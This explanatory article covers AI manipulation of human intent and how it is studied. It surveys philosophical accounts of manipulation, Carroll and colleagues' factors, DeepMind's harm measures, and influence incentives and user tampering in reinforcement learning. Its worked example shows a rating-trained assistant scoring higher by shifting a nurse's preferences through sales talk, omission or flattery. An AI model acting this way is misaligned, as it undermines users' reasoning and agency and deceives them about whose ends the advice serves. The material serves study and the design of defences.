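# How AI Systems Can Manipulate Human Intent, and How Intent and Control Are Measured

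## What do intent and control mean when a person works with an AI system?

AI systems can change what people set out to do. A chatbot that gives advice, a feed that selects videos and an assistant that drafts plans all affect what their users believe, want and choose, and can do so even if no designer intended it. Much of this influence is harmless or useful. It becomes manipulation when it works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, though philosophers disagree about exactly which influences count. Manipulation by AI systems is a problem in AI safety, the field that tries to keep these systems from causing harm. Researchers study it using concepts and methods from philosophy, psychology, neuroscience and decision theory.

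Intent, or intention, means a person's commitment to a goal or a course of action. Control here means the person's control over their own choices and the results of those choices. AI safety researchers also use "control" for an operator's ability to keep an AI system in check, which is a separate subject. Even in an ordinary decision, wanting something can differ from intending it, and feeling in control can differ from being in control, though everyday speech tends to blur these distinctions.

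### Belief, preference, intention and action

Suppose a nurse has two job offers, one from a large hospital in another city and one from a clinic near her home. She describes both to an AI assistant and asks which she should take.

Suppose a woman thinks a job at a hospital would pay more. That is a belief, and she can check it against the contract. She would also rather have free evenings than extra money, which is a preference that the contract can't prove wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and ranks one thing against another.

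People's preferences are often unfinished. The nurse may already have a ranking that a little reflection would bring out. But she may never have weighed a specialist career against living near her parents, in which case she could arrive at any of several rankings, and nothing yet determines which. An assistant then has no existing preference to discover, and the order in which it presents the considerations could help determine what she ends up preferring.

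Now suppose she settles on the clinic. She has formed an intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that even a person's strongest desire falls short of an intention, because it need not involve any commitment to act. An intention controls conduct, resists reconsideration and serves as a starting point for further planning. So the nurse stops comparing offers, gives notice and works out the bus route.

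Bratman also points out that people can choose between two options while knowing that neither is better, so choosing must involve more than ranking them. Choice and ranking also differ in weakness of will, as when a smoker concludes that he ought to quit but decides to carry on. An adviser could therefore change the nurse's intention without changing her ranking, for instance by pressing her to decide tonight.

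Not all philosophers accept Bratman's view. Some who follow Elizabeth Anscombe deny that an intention is a mental state, and say that to intend something is to be already on the way to doing it. Others hold that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it. Bratman's account is useful for studying influence because it describes a commitment that exists before the person acts, and that something could therefore change before then.

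Donald Davidson, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an action as something an agent does that is "intentional under some description". Signing the clinic's contract is an action because the nurse signs intentionally under the description "accepting the clinic job". If signing the contract also gives up a pension right that the assistant's summary left out, her signing is not intentional under the description "giving up a pension right".

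### Being in control and feeling in control

The nurse's actual control is the extent to which her choices determine what happens. If the hospital filled its post yesterday, her choice between the two jobs makes no difference to where she will work, whatever she believes. She may still have a sense of agency, which *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) defines as the feeling of control over actions and their consequences.

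People usually feel in control when they are, but Moore collects cases where the feeling and the actual control don't match. A survey in New York found that most buttons at pedestrian crossings do nothing because timers run the lights. People press them anyway and seldom notice. In the 1960s, the sociologist Henslin saw cab drivers in St. Louis playing a dice game throw hard when they needed a high number and gently when they needed a low one. People can also move without feeling that they control the movement. One patient with schizophrenia reported that his or her fingers picked up a pen, "but I don't control them".

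Moore concludes that the brain constructs the sense of agency rather than simply registering the facts. This flexibility is useful because it lets people feel in charge of a keyboard even though they see almost none of the steps between pressing a key and the letter appearing on the screen. A chat assistant hides far more steps, so a user's feeling of being in charge is weak evidence about who or what determined the outcome.

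With buttons and dice, people misjudge what their actions bring about. An adviser can influence them earlier, while they are still making up their minds. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, therefore divides the sense of agency into three levels. Outcome-level agency is the experience of causing an external effect, such as a light coming on. Action-level agency is the experience of moving one's own body. Decision-level agency is the experience of originating a decision and committing to it, which can happen without any movement, as when someone resolves to say nothing. Kong says there is almost no research on decision-level agency, and argues that generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) makes this research urgent because it can shape a decision while it is forming.

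Kong's paper proposes a theory with predictions to test, so it does not establish that assistants have this effect, but it helps clarify the nurse's difficulty. She signs the contract herself, gets the job she signed for, and sincerely says she chose it, so she feels agency at all three levels. Yet if the assistant left a third offer out of its comparison, it made part of the decision for her, and she would not be able to tell from her own experience.

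### Intent alignment

One influential view in AI safety is that an assistant should try to do what its user, such as the nurse, wants. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) says that an AI system is aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave this property the more specific name "intent alignment".

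Under this definition, alignment depends on an assistant's motive, not its competence. In Christiano's example, an assistant believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned because it was trying to do what H wants. Similarly, an assistant that recommends the hospital because it misjudges how much the nurse cares about money has made a mistake without being misaligned. Christiano adds that an aligned system would also try to do what H wants when deciding whether to ask about H's preferences. It would weigh the importance of the decision and its confidence in its guess against the annoyance of another question.

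Christiano acknowledges that it is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI system, and that "what H wants" is even more problematic than "trying". *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) also points to a gap on the person's side of the definition, since very fast systems may have to act in situations for which no human operator has given an instruction or even formed a clear intention.

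The definition also doesn't specify when the person has to want something, and the rest of the subject builds on this gap. The nurse may want something different after the conversation than she did before it, and an assistant could be trying to serve either want.

### The one-way picture and the loop

In practice, engineers have mostly closed that gap by training systems as if what people want were fixed. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives rewards, which are numbers that score what it has done. The training procedure then adjusts the system so that actions that earned high rewards become more likely. To make a system serve people, engineers need a rule that assigns rewards in line with human preferences, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that existing techniques use a single, static rule. Such a rule doesn't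 settle which preferences count when a person changes. If the nurse wants free evenings in January and a specialist career in June, a fixed rule can't match both.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2024), in *Position*, argue against the assumption behind this practice, which is that human intention is an input the AI system does not affect. An earlier summary of their argument includes a diagram of the usual approach to safe AI, with arrows running from causes to effects. No arrow leads into the box for human evaluation, which means that people judge the system but nothing in the diagram influences their judgement.

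A little notation makes the difference exact. Let $I_t$ be the person's intention at step $t$ of a conversation and $a_t$ the system's output at that step. The one-way picture is

$$I_t \rightarrow a_t \rightarrow \text{outcome}.$$

The person may still change their mind on this picture. A letter from a friend could do it, or a bad night's sleep. What the picture excludes is that $a_t$ is among the causes. The loop puts it back:

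$$I_{t+1} = f(I_t, a_t, e_t),$$

where $e_t$ stands for everything else that happens to the person and $f$ for whatever process turns these into the next intention. The new intention prompts the next output, which feeds into the intention after that.

The loop makes users' own reports an unreliable test of success. If a researcher asks the nurse six months later whether the assistant helped her to get what she wanted, she will judge by what she wants now, which the assistant's advice may have helped to form. A high score could mean that the system served her intention, but it could equally mean that her intention moved towards what the system offered.

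*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) assembles several decades of research indicating that intentions and preferences are this changeable. After making a choice, people often come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. They favour a medical treatment when told the chance of survival and turn against it when told the equivalent chance of death. Their stated preferences also differ depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them. So even an assistant that only asks the nurse how much salary matters to her influences her answer.

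Most of that evidence comes from psychology and economics and involves no AI system. It makes the loop plausible but gives little indication of how strongly any particular assistant drives it. Kanwal and Tran also sort wants from shortest-lasting to longest-lasting, into momentary urges, practical goals, a person's identity, and broad values. Advice that changes a person's urges may not change their values.

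A loop is also not bad in itself. Most people approve of teachers and parents shaping what children want, and of public health campaigns trying to change what smokers want.

### Where the question came from

The worry that AI systems might manipulate what people want is older than chat assistants. It took hold with recommender systems, which select what someone sees next on a video site or social network. These systems base their selections partly on what a person watched before, which itself depended on earlier selections. Researchers had proposed remedies for recommenders that polarise their audiences before anyone applied the same reasoning to general-purpose assistants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), citing papers from 2022 onwards, describes the general concern that a system that optimises for a person's current preferences risks shifting or manipulating those preferences.

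In a 2023 preprint, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew considered the extreme case of this concern. They imagined AI systems far more intelligent than people that also had every property safety researchers usually ask for: a perfect understanding of human values, complete truthfulness and no desire for power. A revised version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024.

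One thesis is that AI systems which are truthful and aligned to human intent can still deprive people of agency, because interacting with the systems changes the very intentions they serve. Agency here means the lasting ability to choose worthwhile goals and achieve them. Preserving people's long-term agency may therefore be a better standard than satisfying their intent, and designers may need to make it a separate, explicit objective.

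Of the two versions, the 2023 summary makes the stronger claim. It says that people will lose agency "by design rather than accident" and calls this result guaranteed, citing simulations of simple artificial agents as support. The ICML abstract says only that preserving agency "may be a more robust standard". The summary also draws on the gap Moore describes between feeling agency and having it. It argues that people evolved a feeling of agency as a proxy for real influence over the world. The proxy worked for most of human history, but the feeling could persist while people's actual influence shrinks.

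A reader of the summary objected that agency needs no special treatment, because people value having several good options and a system that properly learned human values would learn to protect those options. The author replied that agency has to take priority, and probably has to be kept out of the ordinary optimisation, because a system that trades many goals against one another will otherwise gradually reduce it. The author added that human values are flexible and that biology sets no hard limit on how far they can shrink. Much of the argument depends on that last claim, which is partly empirical because it depends on how far a system can actually change what people want.

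### Testing for influence

If nurses who consult an AI assistant choose clinics more often than nurses who don't, the assistant may have swayed them, or undecided nurses who already leaned towards clinics may have been more likely to consult it. Observation alone can't show which explanation is right, so researchers can run a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who uses the system and who, as the control group, does not. With enough people, the groups are alike at the start apart from chance differences, so a later difference in what they believe, intend or do gives an estimate of the system's effect.

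The estimate is an average, so it can't show whether the assistant changed a particular nurse's mind. It also doesn't distinguish the influence of a good argument from that of a misleading one.

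## What separates manipulation from legitimate persuasion?

Suppose an experiment finds that an AI assistant changes people's minds equally often with a sound argument and with a guilt trip. Most people would object only to the guilt trip, so the size of the effect can't distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion. Philosophers have offered several explanations of what does. Depending on which is right, a researcher studying AI should examine the message, the state of mind it produces, what the user knows about the message, or the process that selected it.

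The usual benchmark is rational persuasion, which means influence through reasons and evidence that a person can examine and reject. If an assistant points out to the nurse that the clinic's contract has no night shifts, she can check the contract and decide how much nights matter to her.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning makes the category either too narrow or too broad. Subliminal advertising would fit the definition if it worked the way people imagine, with a message too brief to notice sending viewers out to buy a Coke, but most manipulation doesn't work that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that someone who gives in to a guilt trip has not stopped deliberating, so a strict version of the definition excludes guilt trips. A looser version, which counts any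 non-rational influence, is too broad because it would treat dressing up for a job interview as manipulation.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo tries to avoid both problems. He argues that manipulators exploit a person's reasoning rather than bypass it, so that she responds badly to the reasons she has. This fits the guilt trip well but leaves open which reasons count. An assistant that talks the nurse out of pursuing a higher salary might make her respond worse to her own priorities but better to her long-term interests.

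In 1996 Robert Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is relevant to the choice. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to make that person fall short of these ideals. Shakespeare's Iago is the model case because he fills Othello with false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions.

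Nagging is the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation works by causing mistakes. A teenager who begs for a new phone every evening does so openly and gives the parent no false belief. Noggle's 2025 "Mistake Account" answers that such pressure works through weakness of will, which is also a mistake. That may be true of some parents, but others could, without making a mistake, decide that ending the nagging is worth buying the phone.

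Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is distinguished by being hidden. They compare two stories about a woman who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, friends parade fine martinis in front of her. She knows what they are doing, so if she drinks, the choice is hers, however bad. In the second, different friends who know she worries about her weight post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where they expect her to see them. She stays sober, which she agrees is better, and never learns of the plan. Susser and colleagues say that only the second group manipulated her. People who know that someone is trying to sway them can take that into account when they decide, and the second group denied her that chance.

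Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* challenges this account with examples of manipulation that the target can see. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who had no plans to have children, starts seeing baby products online as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why the advertisements have appeared and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision anyway. Susser and colleagues reply that the target in such cases was coerced if she couldn't resist, and simply swayed by bad reasons if she could. This reply is consistent, but it puts many ordinary guilt trips and cases of emotional blackmail in categories that few people would choose for them.

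By Klenk's own definition, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons for it. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk calls this attitude indifference rather than carelessness, because manipulators often plan with great care. The definition is appealing for AI because it can be applied without finding an evil intention in the algorithm or at the company. For example, the function of YouTube's "watch next" algorithm is to keep people watching, and it selects videos without regard to whether they give anyone a good reason to watch.

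The drawback of this definition is that it also covers many ordinary sales pitches, and even a parent who gets a small child into a coat by making a game of it. Klenk accepts this and says that manipulation is often permissible. But people use the word in large part to mark conduct as objectionable, which it no longer does under this definition.

### Deception, coercion and nudging

Deceiving someone means causing them to hold a false belief, usually on purpose. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as one kind of manipulation, as do Susser and colleagues. Manipulation can also use true statements. In Carroll and colleagues' example, someone tries to keep a person from boarding a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

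Coercion changes a person's options rather than their understanding of them. Susser and colleagues imagine a car dealer who wants her sales team to work late in summer. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer, so there are more commissions to earn, or she can offer overtime pay. The team can refuse in either case. If she instead threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she leaves them no acceptable alternative, and they comply because they understand their situation.

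A nudge changes how options are presented without forbidding any of them or significantly changing what they cost. For example, a cafeteria may place fruit at eye level, or a surgeon may quote an operation's survival rate instead of its death rate. Defenders of nudges often argue that options have to be arranged somehow, so choosing an arrangement deliberately can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an analogy. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing door so that the rival misses the interview. Similarly, an assistant has to list the nurse's options in some order, but that doesn't justify an order that training favoured because it sells, as it would an arbitrary one.

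### Four factors for AI systems

Definitions that require a manipulator to intend something are hard to apply to software. An algorithm might test thousands of notifications and keep whichever ones raise purchases. Some of those may use tactics that people would call manipulative in a human salesperson, though no human chose them. Some philosophers have said that manipulation doesn't require intent, others that the algorithm doesn't manipulate because it lacks intent, and others that it manipulates only in a looser sense.

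Carroll and colleagues instead break manipulation into four factors that researchers could study separately: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. In a definition from one version of their abstract, quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a system is manipulative if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human" or another agent, intentionally and covertly. Because of the words "as if", the definition can apply whether or not the system has a mind. Similarly, one can say that a chess program is trying to protect its queen, and test that claim by threatening the queen.

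A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way when that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of the causes and effects that link the system's actions to its reward. If a path goes through the user's preferences, the system can increase its reward by changing them. An incentive isn't enough for manipulation, because training may never lead the system to act on it. It isn't necessary either, because a language model can learn manipulative behaviour from the novels and web pages it was trained to imitate. It is also hard to decide which parts of the diagram represent a person's beliefs and which represent their preferences.

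Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when its behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning about how an action serves some objective. This excludes accidents, such as a system hitting on a harmful trick once while trying random actions. They describe a proposal by co-author Hal Ashton, borrowing from criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Foresight is hard to establish in a language model because its picture of the world is implicit in its internal workings. A behavioural test may be easier. If flattery stops working on a user and the assistant keeps its influence by switching to guilt, planning is a reasonable explanation.

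Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people whether the system influenced them, but they may be wrong, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead measure how well users understand the system, for example by having them predict what it will do. Under a demanding standard of understanding, almost every AI system would count as covert, because even its designers can't fully explain its behaviour.

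The remaining criterion is harm. Under one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition means estimating what would have happened otherwise. For a social media feed, the comparison could be posts in date order, a random selection, a competitor's feed or no social media at all, and each could give a different answer. People's views also drift on their own, and some of the changes a system causes are improvements, as when a news feed keeps its readers informed.

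Carroll and colleagues suspect that covertness is a prerequisite for manipulation. They class influence that people know about as persuasion if people agree to it, and as coercion if they don't. The nagging teenager is a problem for this scheme too. The parent knows about the nagging and doesn't agree to it, so the scheme would class it as coercion, even though the parent can still say no.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

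*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. By that definition, manipulation always involves process harm, because the attempt fails to respect the person's own deliberation even if it has no effect. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt also changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests.

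Akbulut and colleagues use a different proxy for each kind of harm. For process harm, they measure propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues such as recognisable pressure tactics. For outcome harm, they measure efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs and behaviour change compared with a control group. Both proxies are inexact, because a model can mislead by omission without using any listed cue, and the efficacy measure also includes changes produced by good arguments. For the second reason, they call it persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy.

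The European Union's AI Act largely judges manipulation by its outcomes, but there are practical reasons to consider a model's behaviour as well. Developers can observe that behaviour before they release the model, whereas its effects on the public come later, and researchers cannot ethically run experiments designed to cause participants serious harm. Another concern is that an effect too small to matter to one person could matter across a whole society.

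The claim that manipulation always does some harm is more contentious. Akbulut and colleagues mean that manipulation always counts against an action, though other considerations may outweigh it. On this view, an interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing a bomb's location does something bad for a very good reason. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, however, argues in a 2025 book that manipulation isn't even typically bad, since people constantly use small non-rational influences to calm one another's insecurities and get through awkward moments.

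### Four cases

The accounts are easier to compare when they have to judge the same events. In each of these cases, an assistant affects what the nurse does:

- **A one-sided argument.** The assistant recommends the hospital and lists its higher pay and better training. Everything it says is true, but it leaves out the night shifts.
- **Flattery with a good result.** It tells her that she is the most gifted nurse it has ever come across. She applies for a specialist course that suits her, and does well.
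- **An undisclosed sponsor.** It recommends the hospital for accurate and relevant reasons, drawbacks included. The hospital pays the company that runs the assistant, which she doesn't know.
- **A requested reminder.** She asks it to remind her every Sunday to work on her application, and it does.

| Case | Bypassing reason | Faulty mental state | Hidden influence | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
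| One-sided argument | No on the strict version; yes on Renzo's, if the omission leads her astray | Yes, if she comes away with a distorted picture | Yes, if she thinks the advice is neutral | Yes, if the assistant uses these arguments only because they work |
| Flattery, good result | No on the strict version; yes on the loose one | Yes, if she believes it | Yes, unless she sees what the praise is for | Yes, if the praise is there only because it works |
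| Undisclosed sponsor | No | Only in what she believes about her adviser | Yes | No, if the aim of the wording is to show her the real reasons |
| Requested reminder | No | No | No | Yes, if the feature exists only to keep her using the app |

The two accounts disagree most about the sponsor. Susser and colleagues would call the advice manipulation, because someone else's plan is shaping a decision the nurse believes is her own. Klenk would not, because his definition concerns only the method, and an honest account of her reasons doesn't show indifference, whoever paid for it. In practice, a sponsor's money tends to affect which reasons an adviser mentions, and then both accounts would call the advice manipulation.

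Klenk discusses the meditation app Headspace, which sends its users messages encouraging them to be mindful. On Klenk's account, the messages are manipulative if the designers would have sent them simply to increase use, even if they gave nobody a reason to meditate. The same reasoning applies to a reminder the nurse requested, but it seems perverse to say that an app manipulated her by doing what she asked. Carroll and colleagues' factors give a more sensible answer. The app may have an incentive to influence her, and even something like intent, but nothing is covert and she comes to no harm. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about a student who asks a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics.

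On most of the accounts, the text of the one-sided argument doesn't show whether it is manipulative. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she has worked out that such arguments win elections. Klenk thinks she manipulates them, although a sincere politician could have given the same speech. A researcher with only a transcript of the nurse's conversation would have to guess why the night shifts were missing.

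The flattery case shows why DeepMind's distinction between process harm and outcome harm is useful. The nurse's application went well, so the flattery caused no outcome harm, but it caused process harm if she applied because of a false belief about her talent. The undisclosed sponsor is a similar case, though someone checking for a list of manipulative cues would probably notice the flattery and not the sponsor.

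These scattered verdicts partly support Cohen's view that manipulation has no exact definition. Cohen treats it as a cluster of features, including secrecy, unwanted effects and the use of psychological weaknesses. On this view, an influence is more manipulative the more of these features it has and the more strongly it has them. Another philosopher, Anne Barnhill, suggests proceeding without a definition by identifying the feature that made someone complain and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem.

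### Would the influence survive disclosure?

One test is whether the influence would still work if the nurse knew exactly what the assistant was trying to get her to do, and how. If it wouldn't, it was relying on her ignorance. The philosopher Alan Strudler similarly proposes that a chain of events is manipulative if it changes someone's behaviour only because they are unaware of it. The requested reminder would clearly still work, but the one-sided argument probably wouldn't, since she would look up the night shifts.

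But the test can miss manipulation, and it can also count sound advice as manipulative. Zaire already knows everything that disclosure could tell her about the baby advertisements, and they still work on her. Allen Wood, who has written about manipulative advertising, finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that people can be manipulated without being deceived. In the case of the sponsored recommendation, the nurse might reject entirely sound advice after learning about the money. Her reaction would be defensible, since she had been relying on the assistant's independence as well as its reasons, but the failed test doesn't show that anything was wrong with those reasons.

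Even in Susser and colleagues' own example of manipulation, the influence might survive disclosure. A martini contains the same number of calories whoever posted the article, so the drinker might well stay sober after finding out about her friends' plan.

It is also unclear how much a system would have to disclose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues think it need not, because smokers can work out for themselves that health officials want them to quit and are appealing to fear and disgust. People routinely rely on assumptions of this kind, which are usually right, and disclosure matters when the truth would upset them. By this standard, an assistant need not explain its training to the nurse, but it should mention the hospital's money.

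Klenk has a more basic objection to making manipulation depend on whether the target notices it. On the hidden-influence account, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride has not manipulated anyone if the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman would have done exactly the same to a less alert customer. This puts part of the responsibility on the victims. Klenk expects governments to find it easier to tell the public to be more careful than to regulate manipulators.

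### Would the person endorse it on reflection?

Zaire objects to the advertisements because she doesn't want advertisers to affect her in this way, not because she lacks information. A test based on her own approval can take that into account. Wood describes manipulation as influence that disrupts the ways of choosing that people "would critically endorse if they considered the matter" lucidly and without error.

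Wood's wording is about how people choose rather than the result. The nurse may be glad she took the specialist course and still dislike having been flattered into it. An assistant that asked only whether she was happy with her decision would miss this.

Approval also doesn't prove that there was no manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. She might thank him later, and he may well have done the right thing, but it would still have been better if he had found an honest way. Sarah Buss goes further and argues that autonomous people wouldn't reject all manipulation even if they could, because some of it is a normal part of falling in love. So the test is better at showing which influences a person can accept than which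 ones are manipulative, though knowing what a person can accept may be more useful to someone designing an assistant.

A serious objection is that the assistant may itself have produced the nurse's approval, through the same loop that makes her later satisfaction a poor measure of its success. The test relies on people's own judgement, and gaslighting damages that judgement by making them doubt it so that they depend on someone else's. A lonely user might strongly approve of a chatbot that had slowly convinced him that all his friends were unreliable. Wood's condition that the person be lucid and free of error rules this out in principle, but someone then has to decide which of the user's new opinions are errors, and he won't think any of them are.

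One way to avoid relying on approval that a system has manufactured is to ask people what they want before they use it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and have its recommender system take the answer into account. But most people who use a social network have been on it for years, so it may already have shaped their answers. Others, like the nurse before she has weighed a career against living near her parents, don't yet have an opinion to record. Earlier wishes can also be worse than later ones. For example, a student who would never have agreed to become interested in mathematics may be delighted that it happened. Finally, a platform that follows its users' considered wishes will lose money if they want to spend less time on it.

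For these reasons, Carroll and colleagues would also ask people afterwards whether they approve of the change. Comparing their answers from before and after assumes that a person's earlier and later selves are comparable, which philosophers dispute.

The nurse could also give her opinion before the conversation, right after it, after a month without the assistant, and after a long talk with a friend who works at the hospital. Someone could tell her about the sponsor before one of these occasions. If her approval depends on the assistant's continued presence, or on hearing only one side, it should weaken in at least one of these conditions. Approval that holds up in all of them is better evidence, though a system that had permanently changed her values would also pass this test. If her answers conflict, someone still has to decide which one to treat as her real view.

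## Why might an AI system gain by changing what its user wants?

When a company trains an assistant on users' ratings, the timing of those ratings determines which of a user's changing opinions count. If the company asks for a rating after the assistant has had time to affect the user, the assistant can earn a better one either by giving her more of what she wants or by leading her to want something easier to provide. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns high ratings, so the assistant can come to change what users want without anyone at the company planning it.

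### Two conversations with the nurse

Suppose the nurse talks to the assistant twice and rates each conversation out of ten, and training rewards the assistant for the total of the two ratings. In the first conversation, the assistant can either compare her two job offers evenly or promote hospital careers. She wants a comparison, so she would give the even comparison 8 and the promotion 5.

A month later, she has turned down both offers and asks the assistant to find other vacancies. Hospitals in her region are hiring, but clinics aren't. If she still wants free evenings, the assistant finds few jobs that suit her, and she rates it 4. If the sales talk has made her want a specialist career, it finds plenty, and she rates it 9.

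Comparing the offers evenly therefore earns 8 + 4 = 12 points, while the sales talk earns 5 + 9 = 14. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the highest-scoring policy here changes what the nurse wants. She marks both conversations honestly, since she really is happier with the second one than she would have been after an even comparison.

An objective contains an influence incentive if a system can score higher on it by changing the person. Here the incentive comes from counting the second mark. If training counted only the mark from the first conversation, the even comparison would score higher, 8 to 5.

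The sales talk might not work, of course. If it changes her mind with probability $p$, the second mark averages $9p + 4(1-p)$, which brings the expected total to $9 + 5p$. That beats 12 only if $p$ is above 0.6. But suppose she comes back ten times instead of once, and that any change in her lasts. The sales talk still costs three points, once, and if it works it now gains five points on every visit. It pays whenever

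$$3 < 10 \times 5p,$$

which means whenever $p$ is above 0.06. A sales talk that fails nine times out of ten is then still worth trying. More generally, if influence costs $c$ points now and a successful attempt gains $g$ points in each of $n$ later conversations, it pays when $c < npg$. A system with many repeat users can gain from very unreliable influence.

The marks are invented, but the incentive doesn't depend much on their exact values. It requires that what the assistant says can change what the person wants, and that some wants are easier to satisfy than others.

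### Drawing the incentive

Researchers can find incentives like this one without knowing any of the numbers, by drawing a causal influence diagram. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, used one to analyse systems that recommend news and social media posts. Squares in the diagram stand for the system's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. Written out as paths, the diagram for the nurse is

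$$A_1 \rightarrow R_1 \qquad\quad A_1 \rightarrow W_2 \rightarrow R_2 \qquad\quad A_2 \rightarrow R_2,$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are what the assistant says in each conversation, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are her marks, and $W_2$ is what she wants by the time of the second conversation.

The middle path, which runs through the nurse's wants, creates the incentive. Deleting either arrow on that path would remove the incentive, because either the assistant couldn't change her wants or her wants wouldn't affect its score. The diagram can't show whether the assistant would gain by changing her wants, which depends on comparing 12 with 14.

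Engineers can miss this path because their models usually include what users click and leave out what users want. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. One student follows politics, while the other clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but an article about national politics will probably interest only one of them. A diagram that explains later clicks therefore has to include the users' interests. Because recommendations can change those interests, the diagram then includes a path from recommendations, through the user's interests, to later clicks.

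Kasirzadeh and Evans call this problem user tampering. They say a system can learn it if the system can change users' interests and would earn more reward by doing so. To decide whether a particular system exploits this opportunity, they compare its policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things, the system is exploiting the opportunity, as a simulated news recommender did in their experiment. A programmer can remove that effect from a simulation and run the training again, but nobody can remove it from real users, so the definition is hard to apply directly outside simulations.

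With user tampering, the scoring rule stays the same and the clicks are real, so a company checking its figures for errors would find none. By contrast, a system that altered its own scoring rule to count worthless recommendations as successes would be falsifying its results.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) had described the problem a year earlier in terms of data. Machine learning methods commonly assume that the data a system meets later will resemble its training data. But the system's own behaviour can change the data it meets, which the paper calls auto-induced distributional shift. For example, if a company scores a recommender on how well it predicts clicks, the recommender can score higher by learning more about its users, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

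An AI system can end up with more predictable users without changing anyone's mind. A news site that publishes inflammatory stories may drive away its moderate readers, and its predictions then improve because the remaining readers are more alike. In the site's totals, this could look the same as moderate readers becoming extreme. Finding out whether the site changed people requires following individual readers, including those who left.

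Causing this kind of shift can also be a system's whole purpose. When a device warns drivers that they are about to crash, they brake, so its prediction turns out false. Krueger and colleagues regard this shift as desirable because the goal is to reduce collisions.

They also explain why an influence incentive can exist for years without causing trouble. The incentive exists if influencing the user would raise the system's score, but the training method may hide it, for example by never letting the system learn from the later effects of its actions. Changing the training method can then reveal the incentive even if the objective stays the same. So a system's good behaviour today is limited evidence of how its next version will behave.

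Removing a system's incentive to change people is also different from giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. Krueger and colleagues generally prefer removing the incentive, because a system that scored better when its users' opinions stayed the same would have a reason to keep good arguments away from them.

### Putting changing preferences into the model

Designers can use a diagram to see where an influence incentive comes from, but they still have to work out what to reward instead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* tries to answer that question by extending the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. In the standard model, the system takes an action $a$ when the world is in state $s$, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a fixed reward function $R$ scores the move.

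The extended model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they judge events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change the world and the person together:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

This expression gives the probability of each new pair of states after action $a_t$. Each cognitive state also has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. The nurse might give a job with night shifts a low score in January and a high score in June.

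An action counts as influence in this model only if it makes the person develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it influences the person in this way. The paper calls this definition broader than earlier ones based on causal influence diagrams. It also covers cases where the reward doesn't depend on the person's new preferences but the best policies change them anyway.

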